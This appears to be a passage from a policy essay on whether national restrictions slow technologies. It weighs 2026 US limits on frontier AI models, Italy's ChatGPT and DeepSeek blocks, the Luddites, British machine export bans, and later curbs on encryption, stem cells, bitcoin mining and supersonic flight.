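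OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, without being ordered to. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the company to offer the model only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a preview for about 20 organisations the next day, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Government testers examined the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

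A White House official told Curi and Caputo that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is formally correct, but two weeks before the request, the government had shut down a competitor's best models with a single letter, and any company would have taken that into account. The request resembles the informal pressure that Chinese regulators put on companies, and it probably worked for a similar reason.

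### How allies reacted

European politicians called the order a "kill switch". In France, the far right, the far left and most parties between them criticized it. Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, the French AI company, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon complained that France was becoming a "digital colony" of the United States. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). A German member of the European Parliament wanted Europe to pool its computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026)).

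Christakis thinks the Europeans misread the order, since Americans lost access to the models too. He seems right that Washington wasn't targeting Europe. But a French hospital that depended on Fable 5 lost access regardless of the motive, and the French government had no warning.

If allies respond by building their own frontier AI, more development will continue abroad during future American slowdowns. But they are far behind, because the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. That is only 17–25% growth a year, and the Commission had not settled how to pay for it. Europe is therefore unlikely to replace much American development during a slowdown of a year or two.

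The more immediate risk is to the chip controls, which need Dutch, Japanese and South Korean cooperation, because the order shut out citizens of all three countries. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. A government that wanted to slow AI worldwide would need those allies, and would do well to warn them before issuing such an order.

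### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, effective the next day. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It was objecting partly to how the models were developed, but it could only stop the service in Italy because OpenAI's models and staff were in California. The company cut off Italian users, responded to the privacy concerns, and restored the service in late April.

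The sudden loss of ChatGPT in one country gave economists a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. They compared how developers' output changed in Italy with how it changed in the other two countries:

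effect of the block = change in Italy − change in Austria and France

Comparing Italy with the other two countries removes the effect of anything that affected all three equally, such as the approach of Easter. In the first two working days of the block, the chance that an Italian developer released a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to developers in the other two countries, which is roughly half the average of about 2.4%. The difference disappeared over the next three working days.

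The reported 50% drop in output was a drop only in releases, which are rare, and only among developers who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile. Broader measures of the same developers' work showed no significant fall, so calling it a drop in output makes it sound larger than it was.

The economists later replaced that draft with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It tracked over 36,000 developers for four working days on either side of the block and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced developers did slightly more work, and project owners accepted more of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave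 wrong answers that beginners could not spot, although it may also have distracted them.

Both versions of the study found that Italians quickly looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point index, than the economists would have expected without the block. Over the week, they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9% through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but hardly changed through the ordinary ones. The economists had no daily data on VPN use, so they could not tell how many Italians got back into ChatGPT.

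Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found clearer harm in a longer study, *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. This is better evidence about a month-long block than a four-day study, because software projects take weeks and people can put off work for a few days without losing it.

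All these results are about people who use AI. They would be relevant to the pace of AI development only if those people were AI researchers, and in 2023 even AI researchers did most of their work without AI.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected from Italians. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

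The order against DeepSeek gave Italy even less influence over the developer than the block on ChatGPT had. OpenAI negotiated its return to Italy, while DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority over it. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so Italians could run the model on their own computers or use copies hosted by other companies without sending DeepSeek any data. DeepSeek continued to release models, including V4.

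| Case | What the government could control | Who went without the model | Ways round the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The developer | Everyone, for up to 19 days | Only other models |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | The developer, by request | Everyone except about 20 organisations, for 13 days | Only other models |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Access from Italy | People in Italy, for about four weeks | VPNs, Tor, other models |
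| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Access from Italy | Italians who wanted the official app | Published weights, other companies' copies |

An Italian user can get around a national block by using a VPN to appear to be in France, so a government with authority only over users can do little more than inconvenience them. A VPN can't help when the model isn't running for the public anywhere, so a government with authority over the developer can remove a closed model from the whole world. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, even the US government would have been too late to remove the model on 12 June.

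### Whether development slowed

None of these restrictions required anyone to stop training, and there is no sign that anyone did. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), exactly 12 weeks after the models they replaced. These releases show that development continued, but the order may still have delayed it, since Anthropic might otherwise have been ready to release the models in August.

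The order could have slowed development in some ways and sped it up in others. Engineers spent part of June on the new classifier instead of other work, and foreign employees lost access to the company's best model. But chips that had been running Fable 5 for customers became available for research, at least until those customers moved to Anthropic's older models.

Any delay was probably small. Bonabi and colleagues found a 6.4% slowdown among Italian developers. If losing Fable 5 for 19 days had slowed all of Anthropic's research by the same amount, the company would have lost about 1.2 days of progress. The true figure could be several times higher because AI does far more of a lab's work now than it did in 2023, though staff could fall back on older Claude models. Even a complete stop for 19 days would have been hard to detect from the dates of releases three months apart.

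Anthropic's internal records would be much more informative. They could show how much compute the company used for training and experiments each day in May, June and July, and whether it postponed scheduled runs. The order may also have created a natural experiment like Italy's, because it applied to foreign employees but not to American ones. If the Americans kept using Fable 5 internally, the company could compare how each group's output changed after 12 June. The difference between the two changes would be a rough measure of how much faster employees build the next model when they have access to a frontier model.

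Evidence of a delay at Anthropic would not show that AI had slowed overall. Researchers would also have to check whether OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs bought more chips, hired more people or started training runs earlier because Anthropic was in trouble. Three weeks is too short for competitors to do most of this. A year-long sales ban would be a better test, because the developer would lose much of the income that pays for its chips and its competitors would have time to respond.

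## The Luddites and Britain's ban on exporting machines

Some earlier struggles over technology lasted much longer than the American order against Anthropic's models. People who want to slow AI down are often called Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Britain was also trying to keep those machines away from other countries, under laws in force from 1695 to 1843.

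### Who the Luddites were

The attacks began in March 1811 in Arnold, near Nottingham, and had spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire by 1812. The long war with Napoleon had damaged trade, food was expensive and many textile workers had no work. They signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed two knitting frames in 1779. *Riotous Assemblies* (Randall, 2006) quotes one letter in which they promised "burning your Buildings down to Ashes" and another in which they blamed a factory's "Dressing Machines".

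Different groups attacked different machines. Knitters in the Midlands broke the wide frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods. Weavers in Lancashire attacked steam-powered looms. Croppers in Yorkshire trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand. They broke the shearing frames that mechanised this work and the gig mills that raised the fibres beforehand.

Most Luddites did not oppose machinery as such. The knitters worked knitting machines for a living, and objected to employers who used the machines to get around the customs of the trade. Luddites in the north-west also petitioned for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. Workshops were scattered across the countryside, which made large strikes impractical, so workers broke machines to pressure employers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". The croppers fit this description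 less well, because the shearing frame threatened to replace them altogether.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, though Lord Byron defended the workers in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities put more than 60 men on trial in York. Many of the accused had nothing to do with the movement, and 30 went free, but some of the rest were hanged and others were transported to Australia. The harsh sentences largely ended the attacks, though a raid in 1816 destroyed lace machines in Loughborough.

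### Why Britain backed the machines

A few decades earlier, the croppers might have had the law on their side. Parliament banned gig mills in 1551, and officials enforced the ban until late in the eighteenth century, according to *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992). Parliament repealed it in 1809, after heavy lobbying by both sides. Less than three years later, the croppers were trying to stop the machines with hammers.

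The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in his 2019 book *The Technology Trap* that this earlier policy was normal. Rulers feared that craftsmen who lost their work would revolt, so they usually sided with the craftsmen. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of the book, cites Emperor Francis I of Austria, who blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology in the early nineteenth century. Another review, *Book review*, reports the bolder claim that most of the key inventions of the early industrial revolution, apart from the steam engine, would have been possible a century or two sooner if guilds had not blocked them. Nobody can test that claim properly, but guilds did block many particular inventions. In the 1560s, Nuremberg's city council threatened to imprison anyone who sold a new kind of lathe outside the inventor's own craft.

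Frey holds that Britain was the first country whose governments sided with inventors over rioting workers, according to a summary by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Mokyr agrees that Britain had plenty of resistance to machines, and that its advantage was a government that consistently sided with innovators.

Frey attributes the change partly to foreign competition. According to a summary of *The Technology Trap*, British governments considered the mechanised factory critical to the country's position in trade. If they had protected the croppers, foreign mills could have taken the business. This is the leakage argument applied to events two centuries ago, and Mokyr gives several cases that fit it. French craftsmen resisted Honoré Blanc's attempts to make muskets from interchangeable parts, and the method became known as the American System. The French inventor of a sewing machine met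 similar resistance, and that industry also took off in America. Within England, cloth-making declined in the western counties, where workers had organised well against machines.

Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, argues more generally that free trade and an open economy are the best guarantees that a country will use the best available methods. He finds an early version of this idea in the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that neighbouring independent states push one another to improve and limit what any one ruler can do.

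Rivalry made it riskier to block new machines, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other countries had rivals too. France competed with Britain throughout the eighteenth century, and its craftsmen still managed to hold back new methods in papermaking and construction. Francis I ruled Austria through the wars with Napoleon and still kept factories out, evidently because he thought upheaval at home was more dangerous than falling behind.

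Frey gives another reason why Britain could take the other side. In an August 2026 article in The Korea Times, he writes that English law had required parishes to support the poor, including those able to work, since 1601. He cites research by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun, who found fewer riots in counties that spent more on relief per person. In his view, China has begun to slow the use of AI in workplaces because it now lacks such a safety net.

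### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

The Luddites lost, but farm workers who attacked threshing machines twenty years later may have done better. Threshing, which separates grain from the rest of the plant, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent and spread across the country, with threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in two years, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

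Historians have disagreed about how much machines had to do with the Luddite and Swing riots. Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that the role of fear of machinery in both "has been greatly exaggerated". Other explanations include Irish immigration, anger over poor relief and news of the revolution in Paris.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested the link between threshing machines and riots. They located the machines using farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and a set of agricultural surveys. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. This comparison could overstate or understate the machines' effect. For example, farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying machines, which would make the effect look smaller.

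So the economists looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but was otherwise unconnected with riots, and they chose the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers mostly grew on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots, though they had been no more violent before 1830. From this, the economists estimated that each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more incidents.

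That number is surprisingly large, since the average parish had only 0.3 incidents. It is probably so large partly because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of those (11%). If the records caught about 11% of machines everywhere, the effect of each actual machine would be about 0.7 incidents (6.5 × 0.11), which is still enough to put machines back among the main causes.

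Mokyr writes that the Swing riots slowed the spread of threshing machines. The blurb of the Spanish edition of Hobsbawm and Rudé's *Captain Swing* goes further, calling the riots the only Luddite movement to succeed and asserting that farm machinery never returned on its former scale. The second claim can't be true of the whole century, since steam threshing became normal on Victorian farms.

There is some statistical evidence for a delay. In the 2017 draft of their study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth found that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. In a 2018 policy brief, they added that farmers there avoided other new machines as well. They also found that patenting was higher the further a parish was from the riots, a pattern that did not exist before 1830. However, these results are not in the main text of the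 published article. The riots were also concentrated in the south and east, so the later growth of northern industry could account for some of the difference in patents.

Resistance probably delayed threshing machines locally, perhaps by many years. Handloom weavers had much less success. They rioted against power looms for three days in Lancashire in April 1826, and the authorities arrested about 20 ringleaders. Robert Skidelsky wrote in the Taipei Times in 2023 that about 250,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1860.

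Mokyr argues that resistance generally works best among people who live close together, know one another and have organised before. The low leakage in farming may also have mattered. A cloth merchant could buy from a mill in another county, but a farmer could not move his wheat fields away from the people who were threatening to burn his barn.

### The laws against exporting machines and skilled workers

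While the government was protecting machines from British workers, it was also trying to keep foreigners from getting them. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or recruiting skilled workers to go abroad. The laws at first covered workers in a few trades and, from 1749, covered those in every trade.

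| Year | What the law did |
|---|---|
| 1695 | First of the textile bans |
| 1718 | Made it illegal to entice skilled workers in certain trades abroad |
| 1749 | Extended this to workers in every manufacturing trade |
| 1774–86 | Added new bans on exporting textile machines and tools, and then equipment for metalworking, glass, pottery and paper |
| 1824 | Let skilled workers leave freely |
| 1843 | Ended the controls on exporting machinery |

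The penalties could be heavy. Under an Irish law of 1785, anyone who recruited a textile worker to go abroad faced a fine of £500 and a year in prison.

Foreign governments recruited skilled workers anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a political exile born near Manchester who spent decades working for the French government. He gathered details of English methods, obtained samples of tools and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Parliament passed several of the laws in response. French manufacturers also sent agents to English workshops, probably during meal breaks, to offer high wages. Once the workers arrived, contracts, debts and a system of passports kept them from leaving. Some employers nevertheless sent workers back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit their friends.

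Americans tried the same thing. *Economic Independence* describes how, from the 1780s, they set up societies to attract skilled immigrants because they feared becoming dependent on British goods. In October 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague, who had built textile machinery there. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a cotton mill in Derbyshire, read about the award in a newspaper and decided to emigrate. He sailed in 1789 without drawings or models, which officials might have seized. In Rhode Island he rebuilt Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine patented in 1769, from memory. It was working by the end of 1790.

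The Cockerill family did something similar on the European continent. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building wool-spinning machines in Verviers, in what is now Belgium, around 1799. His son John founded a large ironworks and engine factory at Seraing, near Liège, in 1817. Their customers could buy machines locally instead of having to smuggle them out of Britain.

### How well the bans worked

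Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy, and found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. In 1775 and 1786 Parliament exempted hand tools for preparing wool, because the people who made them needed the work. After 1825 manufacturers could apply for permission to export particular machines, and the Board spent years deciding which ones to allow.

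Britain had too few customs officers, and they were too easy to deceive. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's findings, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports, with insurance against getting caught. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote home in 1817 that American officials had asked whether he took a false oath to get out of England. They laughed and wrote down his answer, a joke from a seventeenth-century poem about who is to blame when a man has to swear falsely.

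It is harder to tell whether the bans delayed anything. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in 1770. Joseph Hague, a mechanic, sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and built one in Philadelphia within about a year. So the jenny took roughly five years to cross the Atlantic, while the water frame took 21. The law may have helped delay the water frame, but the frame was also more complicated than the jenny, and the American War of Independence was fought in between. Jeremy attributes the timing to markets, technical difficulties and efforts by governments on both sides. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the bans from that of the other factors.

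The bans on skilled workers leaving probably mattered more at first than the bans on exporting machines. In 1783 somebody got a spinning mule, a machine for finer thread, from England to Philadelphia, but nobody there could put it together. Foreign buyers often needed an experienced engineer as well as the machine or its design, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Slater, by contrast, did not need a smuggled machine.

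By the 1820s this was changing. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay, a pioneer of precision tools, told a parliamentary committee that the French could copy the latest machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow replied that the French would need a full-size machine to copy. Both groups had something to gain, since the engineers wanted to sell machines abroad and the manufacturers did not want foreign competitors to have them. Jeremy thinks Maudslay judged foreigners by his own unusual abilities. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate in 1824 but kept controls on machines for another 19 years. That made some sense if machines were becoming more important than the people who knew how to build them.

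Many British industrialists opposed the bans because the bans reduced their sales and gave other countries a reason to develop their own machinery. Critics of today's chip controls make both complaints. Britain's experience supports the first more clearly than the second, which is hard to judge because France and the United States wanted their own industries anyway.

### Comparing the machines with AI

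The Luddites are a poor test of whether a country can slow a technology. They wanted to restrain some machines, and their own government sent an army to stop them. Their defeat shows how a determined state can deal with opponents of a technology, but it is little evidence of what the state could achieve if it agreed with them.

The ban on gig mills is a better test, because the government wanted it to work. It kept a useful machine mostly out of English workshops for more than two centuries. Mokyr's footnotes describe an even more complete case, in which Japan's rulers under the Tokugawa shoguns eliminated the making and use of muskets to keep a monopoly on violence. But neither policy stopped other countries from using the technology, so these governments controlled the pace at home but not at the frontier.

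The export bans show how knowledge leaves a country that is trying to keep it, but they aren't evidence of what happens when the leader slows down, because Britain wanted to stay ahead and its mills kept improving. If Britain had closed its mills, thousands of unemployed mechanics would have had a much stronger reason to leave than Slater did, but foreign manufacturers would have had fewer new British machines to copy. We can't tell from Britain's history which effect would have been stronger.

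AI also develops much faster than textile machinery did. The jenny's five years are about seven to fifteen times as long as the gap between Chinese and American models, which most estimates put at four to eight months. A British minister might not have noticed a delay of a year or two in his records, and it would hardly have changed the course of the industry, but a year's delay in AI could span several generations of models.

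The physical equipment is much harder to copy now. A good mechanic could build a jenny out of wood and metal from local workshops, but a researcher who leaves an American lab can't build an advanced chip factory from memory. A government that wants to slow AI therefore has a better chance of controlling equipment than Britain had. It has a worse chance of controlling designs, because a thief can send a model's weights abroad in hours if a lab's security is poor, whereas Slater had to cross an ocean and spend a year rebuilding what he knew.

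The largest difference is what people fear. The Luddites and the Swing rioters were defending their livelihoods, and they had reason to worry. In a chapter added to his main work in 1821, the economist David Ricardo conceded that machinery could often harm workers. But a country can compensate people who lose their jobs, as English parishes did to some extent. Skidelsky notes that since the arrival of generative AI, the worry has shifted towards a superintelligent system that escapes human control. Poor relief could not make up for that loss of control, which would also harm the owners of the machines.

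This changes the calculation Frey attributes to British governments. They could support the mill owners because the factories made the state richer and stronger, and the people who suffered had little power. Ministers who believed that AI might escape everyone's control would be more like Francis I, who kept factories out of Vienna, even as his rivals built them, because he thought the danger to his own rule was greater. He may have been wrong about factories, but competition from abroad did not force him to allow them.

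## Later national bans on encryption, stem cells, bitcoin mining and supersonic flight

More recent restrictions are better documented than Britain's laws against exporting machines. Since the 1970s the United States has limited encryption exports, public funding for stem cell research and supersonic flights over its territory, and China has banned bitcoin mining. In each case other countries were mostly free to carry on.

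### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which computers could search even in the 1990s. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until 1996 the US government kept encryption with keys longer than 40 bits on its list of munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a licence to export it. Late that year the Clinton administration moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. The department let companies export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with "recovery" features, which would give the authorities a way to read the encrypted data.

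These rules restrained American sellers but not their foreign competitors. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the controls futile "at best", because anyone abroad could download strong encryption code for free.

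The survey has some weaknesses. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it. Hoffman and colleagues were mainly looking for new foreign products, so some of the 149 may have been older ones that the previous survey missed. They also counted products rather than sales. An earlier government study they summarise found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996, though the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving its security.

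Their best example of lost business is Brokat, a German company that sold internet banking software. It broke into the market because German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market, and at most a tenth of its revenue came from encryption. The controls covered only encryption, but they had helped Brokat win a much larger business in banking software. Its success also suggests that the controls had some effect, since its customers would hardly have needed it if browsers abroad had been secure.

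In January 2000 the US government let companies export strong encryption much more freely. It still required a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales to foreign governments and military organisations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the university's own 1999 survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls, but the government was also under other pressure. Committees in Congress had approved bills on the subject, and opponents were challenging the controls in court as a breach of free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

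Many web servers kept accepting weak "export-grade" keys after the rules ended so that old software could still connect. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and servers into using those keys. Americans were vulnerable too, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring the weak versions.

### Federal money for stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body. Scientists usually obtained them by destroying embryos, which many Americans opposed. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that scientists could use federal money to study existing lines of these cells, but not to create new lines or study any created later. They could still use state or private money for both.

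Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what this did to American research. They followed the papers that cited 16 founding articles on embryonic stem cells, and compared them with papers that cited 51 articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and the Bush policy did not affect RNA interference. The comparison works like this:

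relative output = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in stem cell papers) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference papers)

In 2002–03, American stem cell output was about 59% lower than the comparison predicted it would have been without the policy. The shortfall averaged 29% in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The policy may not have caused all of this. American output was already down 51% in 2001, although Bush made his announcement in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the policy may have discouraged scientists more than the policy itself. They also measure American output relative to other countries, so faster growth abroad would look the same as slower growth in the United States.

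The stem cell researchers who recovered best had other sources of money or help. Research output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33% on average, then recovered almost completely, while at other institutions it fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. American papers with foreign coauthors fell behind only in 2001.

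By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect between 2001 and 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's embryonic stem cell papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled, because Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 embryonic stem cell papers in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so even a severe early shortfall would hardly show in their total of 1,847 for the whole period.

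Vakili and colleagues also compared other countries. Those with permissive policies produced 54% of embryonic stem cell papers but only 37% of RNA interference papers. For countries with tight limits, such as Germany and Italy, the figures were 11% and 25%. So the permissive countries seem to have gained mostly at the expense of the restrictive ones rather than the United States. Restrictive countries typically made at least some of the research illegal, while the United States only withheld one source of money, so an actual American ban might have had a much larger effect.

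American states supplied some of the missing federal money, including $250 million in 2007, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. A similar limit on federal funding would probably slow frontier AI even less, because private investors and customers pay for most of it.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that race to guess a number, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses miners make per second. Mining needs very little besides chips and electricity, so it is about as close as we can get to a measured case of leakage in an activity that depends on computing power.

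China had long been the largest bitcoin mining country, though its share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). In June 2021 the government banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation. The world's hashrate dropped to 57 exahashes (57 quintillion guesses) per second on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it was back to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

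China's reported share in January 2022 was 21%. If the world total was almost unchanged while China's share had fallen by more than half, other countries must have added nearly as much computing power as China lost. That puts L, the leakage ratio, close to 1 after about six months. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because foreign miners were already expanding and would have added some of that capacity without the ban. The world total would also have been higher without the ban, which seems to have delayed the network's growth by roughly half a year.

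| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

Kazakhstan's share of bitcoin mining fell again because of power cuts, an internet shutdown and a stricter government. A country that takes in displaced computing still has to supply it with electricity.

The figures for China are doubtful. Its reported share of the world's hashrate rose from zero in August to 22% in September, and nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners never stopped, but used VPNs to appear to be abroad until they felt safe. Some of the reported move abroad that summer therefore probably didn't happen. At its June low, the world's hashrate was also about 70% below its December level, a bigger fall than a country with 46%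 of the total could have caused by itself. This may be partly because one-day readings are noisy, but China's share may also have been larger than reported, since the data Rauchs used covered only about 37% of the network.

Bitcoin mining continued in China despite the ban. In late 2025 the country had 14.1% of the world's hashrate, the third-largest share, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). That was about 145 exahashes per second, more than three times what the country had reported in January 2022. GulfBase (2025) reported that miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in energy-rich provinces. Even a government as powerful as China's struggled to find them, because they work in small, scattered sites and some use off-grid electricity.

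Frontier AI research would be much harder to move than mining, for several reasons:

- **The machines work separately.** A miner can spread them over a hundred sheds. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them.
- **Mining needs few skilled people.** Miners already moved their equipment between provinces to follow cheap hydropower. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the rainy season. An AI lab would have to move its researchers, data and software too.
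- **The reward makes up for lost competitors.** The network issues new bitcoins at a nearly fixed rate. When Chinese miners switched off, everyone else soon earned more from each machine and had a reason to buy more of them. An AI company may pick up a rival's customers, but nothing guarantees that its income will rise in the same way.
- **China let the machines leave.** The United States already requires licences for many exports of AI chips and could refuse them.

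*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes capital moving from bitcoin mining into AI. Former mining sites have the electricity that AI data centres need, but their owners still have to get the chips.

### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, to protect people from sonic booms. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* explains that operators needed special authorisation to fly that fast. The ban also applied to foreign aircraft, so it gave foreign manufacturers no advantage over American ones.

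Britain and France had developed Concorde by then, and the Soviet Union had the supersonic Tu-144 airliner. The ban closed the routes across the United States to supersonic flight, and these should have been among the most valuable in the world. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes for regular service, 14 in all, and they flew them mostly across the Atlantic until 2003. No other manufacturer has put a supersonic airliner into service since.

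It's hard to say how much of this was due to the ban. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. Concorde also used a lot of fuel, which became much more expensive later that year. Several European countries had their own limits on sonic booms, so the United States wasn't acting entirely alone. The ban probably made a weak business worse, but there were too few aircraft to estimate its effect the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells.

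The US ban on supersonic flight over land lasted more than half a century. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it and gave the agency six months to take steps towards this, according to FlightGlobal's *Executive order instructs US FAA to repeal ‘outdated’ overland supersonic ban*. The FAA published its proposal in July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports. The proposal would replace the ban with a noise standard, because pilots of new aircraft can now fly so that the boom doesn't reach the ground. Trump's order, titled "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", was also about competition.

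### Which conditions AI meets

The table compares the four technologies with frontier AI, assuming that the United States restricted it alone.

| Technology | Restricting country's share | Could others copy it? | Did they need that country's market? | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | About 60% of known products in 1997 | Yes, from published code | No | Companies in 35 countries |
| Stem cells | About a third of papers | Yes, with skilled staff | No | Researchers in dozens of countries |
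| Bitcoin mining | 46% of reported hashrate | Yes, with machines anyone could buy | No | Anyone with cheap electricity |
| Supersonic airliners | No aircraft, but a very large market | Only with an advanced aircraft industry | To a large extent | Britain, France and the Soviet Union |
| Frontier AI | The strongest models and about nine times China's compute | Methods yes, advanced chips no | Chinese labs do not | Mainly China |

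The United States had a large share of the encryption industry, but this did little to help it restrict encryption, since programmers elsewhere could write the same software. AI is more like supersonic flight, because it depends on equipment that few countries can make and there are few serious rivals. But Concorde needed routes to and over the United States to have any hope of making money, while Chinese AI labs have a huge market at home and give many of their models away. AI is also far more valuable than Concorde was, so a rival has much more reason to keep developing it.

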